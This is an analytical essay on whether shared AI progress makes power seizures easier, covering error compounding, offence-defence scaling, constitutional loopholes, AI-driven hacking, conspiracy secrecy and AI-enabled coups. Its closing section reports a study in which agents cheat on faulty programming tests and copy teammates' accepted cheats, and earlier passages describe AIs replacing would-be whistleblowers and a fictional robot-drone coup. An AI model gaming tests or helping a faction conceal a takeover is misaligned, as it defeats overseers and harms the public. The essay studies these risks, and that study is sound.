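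Noticing a mistake seems to be much easier when something outside the agent reveals it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models which check their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. In one comparison of older models, the strongest corrected about 17% of its own errors, while a much weaker one corrected about 27%, perhaps because the strong model's few remaining errors were harder to see. In the survival game in *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported. One had 468 building sites rejected before it succeeded with seven. But the agents did poorly on long tasks when no error message prompted them.

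A faction planning in secret would seldom be told that a step had failed. A form that an official rejects can be resubmitted the next day, but an ally who has secretly changed sides has good reason to hide it. The ability to recover from failures therefore lowers the threshold most for plans whose failures are visible and do little harm, and much less for plans in which one unnoticed failure leads to arrests.

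### Failures that come together

The formula p^n also assumes that steps fail independently. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, reports that success falls faster than the formula predicts and attributes this to errors that lead to more errors. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. However, the average for all ten models fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%.

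Correlation between steps can help a plan in which every step must succeed. Suppose the 500 steps fall into 50 groups of ten, and the steps in each group succeed or fail together because they depend on the same judgement, such as whether a particular ministry will cooperate. At 99% reliability, the plan has a 0.99^50 or 61% chance of success, instead of 0.7% with independent steps. Steps fail as often as before, but the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts. If all 500 steps depended on a single judgement, the plan would have a 99% chance. Its length would no longer create a threshold, and raising reliability to 99.9% would hardly matter.

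The situation is different when one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into models' records of their earlier turns and found that even very large models then made more mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards success, did not have this problem, but prompting other models to reason step by step did not fix it. These additional mistakes can use up all the second chances in a plan that allows recovery, though they make no difference if the first mistake is fatal. Correlated mistakes also make voting less useful, since a hundred copies of an adviser that all misread the same general will agree with one another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists how errors compound over long tasks as an open question.

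### Opponents who improve too

A more serious objection is that opponents improve too. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues against AI doom, believes that an agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on its abilities relative to other agents', not on their absolute level. If this is also true of states, a shared improvement helps a faction's opponents wreck its plan as much as it helps the faction carry it out. In the example of the 500-step plan, opponents who become good enough at causing failures could push the reliability of each step from 99.9% back to 99%, and the plan's chance of success from 61% back to 0.7%.

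Opponents can also stop an AI by changing the rules, even if none of them can match its skill. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI trader that gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant, and that anyone who still wanted shares would have to turn up in person and sign for them on paper.

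A simple model shows how much opposition it takes to remove a threshold. Suppose that an action needs a competence of 100 when nobody opposes it, and that each point of the opponents' competence adds β points to the difficulty. If both sides have competence c, the action becomes feasible when c is at least 100 + βc, which means

c ≥ 100 / (1 − β), provided that β is less than 1.

Both sides need a competence of 200 when β = 0.5, and 1,000 when β = 0.9. Opposition raises the threshold in these cases, but a large enough shared improvement still crosses it. If β is 1 or more, difficulty grows at least as fast as competence, so the action never becomes feasible for evenly matched sides, and the commenter's relative view is correct for that action.

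Nobody has measured β for any political action, and it probably varies widely from one action to another. Rivals can do little to stop a party from filling in forms faster, so β should be low for nominations. It should be much higher for a conspiracy, where the opponents' advisers look for the signs that the plotters' advisers try to hide. It may also change over time, for instance if the opponents need months to agree on a response, however good their advice.

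### Jumps that come from the measure

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in AI abilities came from how researchers scored them. If a model gets a point only when every digit of a sum is right, its chance of getting the point is again p^n, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and n is the number of digits. Its score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then shoot up. If it gets credit for each correct digit, the same improvement looks smooth.

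This is a good reason not to treat a sudden success as evidence of a sudden gain in competence. But the threshold remains when partial completion achieves none of the goal. Plotters who complete 499 steps of a coup and fail at the last one may well go to prison, and scoring their attempt differently would not give them power.

The objection is stronger for an executive takeover, because a leader who has removed eight of ten checks on their power has more power than one who has removed two. Better planning may therefore bring steady gains with no threshold, but only if the gains last. If the two remaining checks are a supreme court and an honest election, either might reverse the other eight removals, so the leader again needs every step to succeed.

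## Who gains when every side crosses the same threshold

When every faction becomes able to carry out the same action, it may mostly help those who want to seize power or those who want to stop them. Often each side has its own threshold. An attacker may need to find only one weakness that the defenders have missed, while the defenders have to find them all. If both improve together from a low level, the attacker reaches its threshold first, and the defenders may catch up only after much more improvement.

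Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones expressed it as a ratio. If an attacker must invest $3 million to beat a defender who invests $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this definition implies $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. The argument that equal gains cancel out also assumes that scaling up both sides equally leaves the outcome unchanged.

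Garfinkel and Dafoe instead hold the ratio fixed and ask how well the attacker does as both sides invest more. Let F(A, D) be the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, their measure is

F(D/R, D),

which they call success-from-a-ratio. When only the ratio matters, it stays the same however large D becomes. But it may also rise while investment is low and fall once investment is high, so that equal growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

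### Two searches for the same flaws

Their simplest example is a search for flaws in software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Suppose that a program has N flaws and that each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws. The defenders miss N − min(N, D), so each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − min(N, D))/N of being one that they missed. The attacker can therefore expect to hold

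E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. If there are ten flaws and both sides make an effort of 2, the result is 2 × 8/10, or 1.6. Equal efforts of 5 give the attacker 2.5 zero-days, efforts of 8 give 1.6 again, and efforts of 10 give none. The attacker does best when both sides have found half the flaws.

Being stronger helps the attacker only until the defenders have found every flaw. With twice the defenders' effort, the attacker can expect five zero-days when the defenders have found five of the ten flaws, but none when they have found all ten.

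When each side finds only a few flaws out of very many, they rarely find the same ones. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the defenders' work still leaves the attacker with 9.9 zero-days on average. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used similar reasoning in 2005 to argue that defenders gain little from looking for flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

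The searches may also be less random than the model assumes. If both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. In the extreme case where both find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who searches no harder than the defenders never gets a zero-day. Similarly, factions whose advisers work alike might find the same weaknesses in each other's positions.

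### Armies, missiles and four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten places where an army could cross, each side can fit at most 1,000 soldiers into any of them, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates its army at as few crossings as the limit allows. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker meets only 100 defenders, and 800 of its soldiers get through. With 2,000 or 3,000 on each side, 1,200 get through. With 4,000, the number falls to 800. With 5,000, nobody gets through, because the 500 defenders at each crossing are enough to stop 1,000 attackers.

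The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 are an example of the middle range. False information about where the Allies would land led the German army to spread its troops among several possible sites, so the Allies could outnumber it on the beaches they chose. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended all the likely beaches more easily. With far fewer, the Allies might have been unable to land enough soldiers to go any further.

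The two models share four properties, and any conflict that has all four will show the same pattern. Local defence superiority means an attack on a fully protected point gains almost nothing. Defensive saturation means that with enough investment, the defenders can fully protect every point. Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be much stronger than the defenders somewhere. Aggregative success means the attack as a whole gains almost nothing if it fails everywhere, but gains something significant if it succeeds anywhere. The pattern can also arise without all four, so a missing property is a reason to doubt that the pattern will appear but doesn't rule it out.

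Missile attacks on a warship probably lack defensive saturation. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the missiles get past. An attack with 50 missiles gets two through, and an attack with 500 gets 20 through, even though the ship also fires ten times as many interceptors. To stop this growth, the ship would have to fill the air with so many interceptors that no missile could pass between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, since the interceptors would get in one another's way. They find saturation more plausible with swarms of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate their movements, but they are far from certain.

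False rumours in an election may behave more like missiles than like software flaws. If a party's rebuttals stop 96% of the rumours about it, multiplying both rumours and rebuttals by ten still lets ten times as many rumours through. There is no finite list of rumours the party could work through in advance.

### Loopholes in a constitution

Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote about military and computer attacks, so applying their conditions to constitutional safeguards extends their work. Suppose a constitution has ten loopholes, such as a clause that lets the president postpone an election in an emergency without specifying who decides whether there is an emergency. Suppose also that a faction planning a takeover and the constitution's defenders each find the same number of loopholes at random, and that the defenders close every one they find.

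| Loopholes each side finds | Average number the attacker can still use | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If one loophole is enough for a takeover, the defenders gain very little until they have found all ten. This is easy to miss because the average number of loopholes the attacker can use starts to fall once the defenders have found half. If a takeover needs three loopholes at once, the attacker has no chance when both sides find two, an even chance when both find five, and no chance again when both find eight. Defenders therefore reach their threshold much sooner when safeguards overlap, so that an attacker has to get round several at a time.

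All of this depends on the defenders being able to close a loophole once they find it. A software company can often release a fix within days, without the hackers' consent, but legislators may need years. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump argued that the US vice president could reject electoral votes, which an 1887 law had left unclear. Congress didn't pass a clearer law until December 2022.

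In December 2024, Germany's parliament closed a loophole before anyone had used it. It moved basic rules about the Federal Constitutional Court, such as the number of judges and their 12-year terms, from an ordinary law into the constitution, so that a simple majority can no longer change them. The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes, so a party with slightly more than a third of the seats could have blocked it. Finding a loophole does defenders little good if the faction that plans to use it can also keep it open. This is usually the case in an executive takeover, because the leader's own majority decides which laws to change.

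New loopholes also keep appearing as legislatures pass laws and courts reinterpret old ones. Suppose two appear each year, and at the end of each year the defenders close a fixed share of the open ones. The number left settles at two if they close half, and at about 0.2 if they close nine-tenths. This is a large improvement, but a patient faction that needs only one loophole will eventually find one open. Better advisers could help legislators check draft laws for mistakes, but they could also help a faction write loopholes in on purpose. If a compliant court is willing to read a loophole into a clear text, there is no limit to the number of possible loopholes, and the defenders can never find them all.

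### Position and timing

Knowing about a loophole is also not always enough to use it, because many loopholes work only for whoever holds a particular office, as with the speaker who set the order of votes. Plotters have a different advantage. According to *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, when AI systems try to take power from people, defensive systems have to obey the law and hostile ones do not, and one successful breach can bring down the whole defence. Similarly, police investigating a conspiracy may need a warrant, while the conspirators can ignore the law.

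Who improves first matters a great deal. In the model with ten flaws, an attacker with an effort of 8 against defenders with an effort of 2 can expect 6.4 zero-days, but only 0.4 if the efforts are swapped. Both sides may eventually reach 10, where the attacker gets nothing, but an attacker who gets there first could do irreversible damage before the defenders catch up.

Even when both sides improve at the same moment, the defenders may need time to use the improvement. Suppose both sides' efforts rise from 2 to 5, then 8, then 10 in yearly steps, and closing a loophole takes a year. The attacker can then use loopholes found this year, while the defenders have closed only those they had found by last year. In the three years after the start, the attacker can expect 4, 4 and 2 open loopholes, instead of the 2.5, 1.6 and 0 expected if repairs were immediate. The difference is larger if both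 sides jump straight from 2 to 10. Defenders who could act at once would leave no loopholes open, but a year's delay would leave the attacker eight.

Rival factions are often both potential attackers and potential defenders. *You don’t understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, argues that the balance differs for each objective and each pair of opponents, and changes if the opponents swap roles. In one of its examples, a country needs three times as many resources to attack as its rival needs to defend, but six times as many to defend as the rival needs to attack. The country is at a disadvantage if it attacks, but at twice the disadvantage if it waits to be attacked. Two parties that discover the same loophole could be in this position. If only one of them can use it, and only once, each has a reason to go first even if both would prefer that nobody used it.

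### AI-assisted hacking and patching in 2026

Software is the best place to test the model, because attackers and defenders have both been getting better at finding flaws with AI. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 security fixes two versions before. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could now find them all, which would put defensive saturation within reach for at least one program.

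The number of fixes cannot settle whether he is right, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had. If it had 300, Mozilla has removed most of them, but if it had 3,000, most are still there. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write repairs and get them to users quickly. Firefox's defenders also had a head start because Anthropic had given Claude Mythos to only a handful of organisations. In the theoretical model's terms, their effort rose before the attackers' did.

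By the autumn, defenders were fixing far more flaws. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. At the start of November, experts had not seen attackers' use of such flaws rise correspondingly (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

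Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). According to the agency, the attackers were using cheap AI models with tools built by security testers. These systems worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned at once from failure, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

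This finding supports the model less directly than it seems to. Garfinkel and Dafoe's equation counts flaws that defenders have not discovered, but the attackers in the autumn mostly used kinds of weakness that defenders already understood. Attackers can still exploit a forgotten password or an outdated program long after experts know how to fix the problem. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed the available fixes.

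Local defence superiority was the condition that failed. In the model, finding a flaw also closes it. In practice, a company publishes a repair and then thousands of organisations have to install it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 organisations do so promptly. Human attackers might not have had time to look for the other 50, but an AI agent can try all 1,000. The two sides' improvements did not cancel out, because the attackers could use theirs immediately and many defenders could not. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws.

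The NCSC's Dave Chismon gave several reasons for the difference in a blog post in September. An attacker's AI system gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. As Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon concluded that defenders cannot yet use AI the way attackers can. Officials protecting a constitution would face much the same difficulties, since they too have to justify their actions and cannot experiment freely on the institutions they protect.

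A test published on 1 December shows how abruptly AI can cross a threshold in attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* puts the median cost of a successful attack by the better model at $168. It adds that the network had no security staff watching it, so the test measured what the models could do almost unopposed, which is close to an absolute threshold.

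KBY Technologies also reports that the NCSC expects models with similar abilities to be freely downloadable during 2027. Defenders therefore have some months in which the strongest systems are mainly held by companies that can restrict their use. The NCSC still believes that defenders have the structural advantage, because they own the systems and can change them, but it warned in its annual report that they will need investment and discipline to use it. The events of 2026 fit the rising half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but they would fit a curve that never comes down equally well. It may take several years of attacks and repairs to tell which is right.

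### Nuclear weapons

Having more nuclear weapons than the other side matters less once both sides have enough to destroy each other. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy a country's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other has 2,000. Unlike an army outnumbered 3 to 1, the smaller arsenal can already do as much damage as the larger one.

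The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once each side can retaliate after suffering a full attack, neither can protect its people by winning the war. A state needs only enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, and it can ensure this without matching its rival's total. Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), likewise lists nuclear weapons among the things that favour the defence, even though they are useless for stopping an army in the ordinary sense.

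Small arsenals create a stronger incentive to strike first than large ones. Suppose that each weapon has an independent 5% chance of surviving a surprise attack. A state with ten weapons would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of losing them all, which might tempt a rival to strike first. With 100 weapons, the chance is 0.6%. If both arsenals grow in step and the survival rate stays the same, striking first loses most of its advantage.

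Not everyone accepts that numbers stopped mattering. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons each, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that the side with more of them tends to get its way in a crisis. Jervis thought American planners were illogical, but leaders who believe superiority matters may act on that belief whether or not it is true.

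The comparison between nuclear weapons and power struggles works only for some kinds of new action, because nuclear weapons are useful for punishing a conqueror but not for running a country. A shared ability to punish tends to protect the existing order, provided that the ability survives the first move. If better planning let every large faction organise a general strike that would make the country ungovernable, a coup would be worth much less, even to the most skilful plotters. But a shared ability to seize power tends to endanger the existing order. If better planning let every faction seize the ministries quietly, the first to try might leave nobody able to retaliate.

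### Whether the balance ever changes much

War deaths seem to count against the idea that technology shifts the balance between attack and defence. As a share of the world's population, they show no clear trend over the past six centuries, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. One proposed explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. A state that invents a better way to attack should expect others to copy it, so it has good reason to look for a defence too. Defenders also adapt when attack becomes cheaper, and the more they have to lose, the more they are willing to spend.

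Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replied that war deaths don't measure the offence-defence balance. When defence is strong, wars may last longer and kill more people, as the First World War did. Changes in territory would be a better measure, and they suggest a long trend towards conquest. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. The trend is suggestive, but much besides military technology has changed in that time, including farming, population and the ability to administer a large state.

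O'Keefe also argued against judging the balance between attack and defence by its long-run average. A state needs an advantage in attack only long enough to conquer its neighbour, and a later return to the normal balance doesn't help the conquered state. He was writing about a possible conflict between humans and AI, but the argument also applies to factions. If equal improvement helps attackers for three years and defenders for the next fifty, one successful takeover in those three years may decide who governs for the fifty.

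An advantage for attackers doesn't guarantee that anyone will attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention an argument by Fearon that such an advantage can make the results of war less predictable, which may deter cautious leaders, though not reckless ones.

The copying explanation is also weaker within a country than between states. A state that conquers a neighbour still has other rivals, who can study its methods and use them in return. But a faction that takes over a government through a loophole then has to defend that government, and it can use its new majority or its control of the courts to close the loophole.

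## Secret coordination on a large scale

A leader who already holds office can often use a loophole openly. Most other ways of seizing power need a group of people to prepare in secret, and secrecy gets harder as the group grows. Any member may confide in a friend, change sides or lose a document. Because one such failure can lead to arrests, each added person lowers the plan's chance of success, just as each added step does.

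Conspirators can limit the damage from a defector by dividing into cells, so that each person knows only part of the plan. If 50 people work in ten cells of five, a member who defects can name four others instead of 49. But the cells also cannot warn or correct one another. If one cell falls a day behind, the others may keep to the original schedule.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows both effects. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000 people. Most of them did not know what they were helping to make, and the American public learned of the bomb only when the United States used it. However, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant handled uranium in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident, because nobody had told them what the material could do. The army had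 to relax its secrecy rules to make the plant safe. Restricting what each worker knew also failed to stop Soviet spying, since some of the scientists who knew the most were passing information to the Soviet Union.

### Grimes's estimate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His model gives every conspirator the same small chance p of causing a leak each year. It assumes that a single leak exposes everything, and it ignores the possibility that outsiders discover the secret for themselves. With N conspirators, the yearly rate of exposure is

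φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee experiment, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In the third case, the FBI's forensic laboratory gave courts misleading evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives a minimum value for p.

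| Case | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest of these rates, which is the best case for the conspirators. At 4.09 in a million, 5,000 people have a yearly exposure rate of about 0.0202. Over five years, their chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−0.101), or 9.6%. For 50 people it is about 0.1%. At the rate from the FBI case, the five-year chance is about 97% for 5,000 people and 6% for 50.

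The choice of rate therefore matters at least as much as the size of the group. To keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years, a conspiracy could have about 2,500 members at the lowest rate but only about 42 at the highest.

### What the estimate can support

Three days after the original paper came out, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had mistakenly applied a formula for a constant rate of exposure to groups that shrink over time. In one of his examples, 5,000 conspirators halve in number every ten years. Their chance of having been exposed peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has been exposed stays exposed. In March, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the changing rate over time. The chance in this example now rises towards about 30%. The mistake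 didn't affect groups of constant size, so the figures for 5,000 and 50 people stand.

The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the conspiracies that never came to light. A sample of only exposed conspiracies may make secrets look more likely to leak than they are. But Grimes also counted the whole staff of the NSA as conspirators, which lowers the estimate. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give 409 leaks per million people per year, a hundred times Grimes's estimate. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, makes the same complaint about the numbers and adds that the sample has no small plots of 10 or 20 people. He also finds a leak rate of a few in a million absurd because people gossip.

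Grimes used large headcounts to give the conspiracy theories the benefit of the doubt, which lowered his estimate of the leak rate per person. He thought the true rate was probably much higher. This was cautious when arguing against a moon-landing hoax, but using the same estimate to judge whether 5,000 people could secretly prepare to take over a country makes their secret look safer than it probably is.

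Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. For example, Frederic Whitehurst exposed misconduct at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen replies that all three at least worked inside the institutions concerned. For plotters in an army, a colleague in the next office who notices something odd may be as dangerous as a member who loses their nerve, and a count of conspirators leaves such colleagues out.

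The Manhattan Project is a useful check on the model. For 129,000 people keeping a secret for three years, the model gives a 71% chance of exposure even at the lowest leak rate. Moscow found out about the project but the public did not, so whether its secrecy failed depends on who was meant to be kept from knowing. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. A coup plot, for example, only has to stay secret until the plotters have taken power.

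Plotters may need secrecy for only a few weeks, but they probably leak much faster than the NSA did. NSA staff kept secrets as part of a legal job and risked prison if they talked, whereas a coup plotter risks prison by staying silent and may earn a pardon by talking. Plotters also have to approach people who may be loyal to the government. If each officer they approach has a 2% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one has done so is 18% after ten approaches and 64% after 50. In Turkey in July 2016, an army officer went to the intelligence agency hours before a coup was due to begin at three in the morning, when most people would have been asleep. The plotters then started in the evening instead.

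### Fewer contacts and fewer people

Better planning could help the same number of people coordinate with less risk. Suppose plotters need 25 recruits and have to ask 50 officers to find them. An adviser that predicts people well might identify 25 who would agree and who are less likely to have second thoughts. If the chance of a report also falls from 2% to 0.5% per approach, the chance that at least one person reports the plot falls from 64% to about 12%. Members who already agree on a goal might also need fewer meetings, because equally good advisers can arrive at the same plan separately, as in Christiano's account of strategy-stealing.

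A good strategic adviser could make a plan feasible that was too risky before, and every faction could have one. But advice cannot reduce the number of recruits below what the task needs. If holding the capital takes at least a thousand soldiers, that many have to receive orders at some point, and any of them can refuse.

Replacing people with AI removes that limit. In Grimes's model, it lowers N, the number of people who could talk, even if each remaining person is as likely to talk as before. The AI does not have to be a better strategist than the people it replaces. If a ministry automates its accounts department with software no more capable than the clerks, fewer clerks are left who could reveal that the minister is paying for a private militia.

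When AI replaces soldiers or clerks, it changes a faction's labour rather than the advice it gets, and that change is much harder to share equally. Two factions can have identical advisers, but only a faction that already controls an army can replace its soldiers with machines. If such a replacement makes a takeover possible, that is therefore weak evidence that better planning alone would have done so.

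The clearest example is the secret military build-up that Davidson and colleagues describe in *AI-Enabled Coups*. At present, building a serious armed force takes many people a long time, and the government would notice a private army long before it became dangerous. They argue that AI could make the work faster and reduce the number of people needed. One project's AI systems could do more thinking about military technology in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once machines can also do physical work, they could design and build weapons without any employees who might report it. A head of state might misuse government purchasing to equip a personal guard, or the head of an AI company might convert civilian factories to weapons production.

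In their fictional example, a company replaces its whole staff with AI and builds a vast network of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials. The company builds the factories openly, but the chief executive hides their purpose and may not even decide on it until the last moment. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments oversee factories according to what they could produce, whatever their owners say they are making.

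The scenario also depends on a large lead in AI. If the government had systems as good as the company's, it might work out what the factories could do and prepare for it. But this would not help much if it lacked the factories to build defences in time.

### When investigators improve too

Equal access also helps the people who look for plots. Researchers have studied this kind of contest most closely in secret nuclear weapons programmes. *Signals in the Noise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes a pilot project that searched public trade data for illicit nuclear deals. Machine learning greatly improved the speed and quality of the search.

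Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest with an index,

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t),

where P is the ability to hide a programme at time t and D is the ability to detect one. They start with P at 20 and D at 50, because most experts think that detectors are ahead. The numbers are illustrative, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the question, not as a forecast. Because the index is a difference, it stays the same if both sides gain equally at the same time.

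Allison and Herzog doubt that concealment and inspection will improve at the same time. Commercial AI companies continuously improve their models' general scientific ability, some of which helps with concealment. Inspectors tend to improve in steps, after a crisis. For instance, international inspectors got broader powers after 1991, when Iraq was found to have been running a large secret programme, most of which they had missed.

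Suppose concealment starts at 20 points and gains ten every year, while detection starts at 50 and gains 50 at the end of every fifth year. Both improve at the same average rate. Concealment catches up after three years and stays ahead for two, until detection jumps to 100. This pattern repeats every five years. A two-month plot could easily be finished while concealment is ahead, but a ten-year weapons programme would have to survive at least one jump in detection.

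The record of nuclear inspections fits this difference between short and long projects. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the inspection system repeatedly failed to find facilities that governments had not declared. Even so, others discovered these weapons programmes, or the governments abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. Long projects give investigators many chances, so they can miss a site one year and still find it the next.

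Investigators may also have a threshold, the point at which a list of suspects becomes short enough to check. In an army of 100,000 people with 50 plotters, a system that flags 99% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else would list about 1,050 people, only one in 21 of them a plotter. If it made a tenth as many false accusations, it would list about 150 people, a third of them plotters. A small security service might manage to check 150 people in time, but not 1,050.

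Who benefits from better detection depends largely on whom the investigators work for. Police who answer to an independent prosecutor may use these tools to uncover a president's plan to cancel an election. Police who answer to the president may use them to find civil servants who are talking to journalists. In an executive takeover, better detection could therefore help the side seizing power, even if everyone's ability to hide improves equally.

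AI work also tends to leave records. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies log how people use their systems and review the logs later, because a single request for help with a coup may look like ordinary lobbying, while a pattern over many months does not. They also want AI systems to alert independent parties when somebody asks for such help. A human member of a cell may know only one part of the plan, but the records of an AI adviser that helped with all of it could contain the whole plan, so anyone who obtained them would learn far more than from arresting one conspirator.

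However, logs offer no protection if the plotters control them. For example, a faction that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no records with the company that made the model.

Large physical projects are harder to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power use from visible features of its cooling equipment, such as the number and diameter of the fans. The true cooling capacity may be twice the estimate or half of it, but that is accurate enough to distinguish a huge site from a small office. The estimate does not show what the computers are doing.

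Weapons production may also become harder to detect. Allison and Herzog note that 3D printing and similar methods could reduce the need for conspicuous factories. The final assembly of a nuclear weapon already needs only a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the large plants that make the uranium or plutonium. Small drones may have no ingredient that is as conspicuous to produce. For now, though, equal access to good advice probably protects more against someone trying to build a secret army than against a short plot by people who already command an army.

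### AI agents as participants

Replacing people with AI removes potential whistleblowers only if the AI systems keep the secret, and it helps the plotters only if those systems do as they are told. The best recent evidence on whether groups of AI agents follow rules is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which covers 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents.

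Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents could submit correct code or report the fault, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

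Seeing a cheat influenced other agents even when it was rejected. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

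These results come mainly from one OpenAI model, and models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

An agent that cheats on a programming test might still refuse to help with a coup. If the pattern does carry over to serious crimes, agents that would refuse to help a faction on their own might agree after seeing others help. But they might also break the faction's own rules, including those about secrecy, after seeing one agent get away with it.

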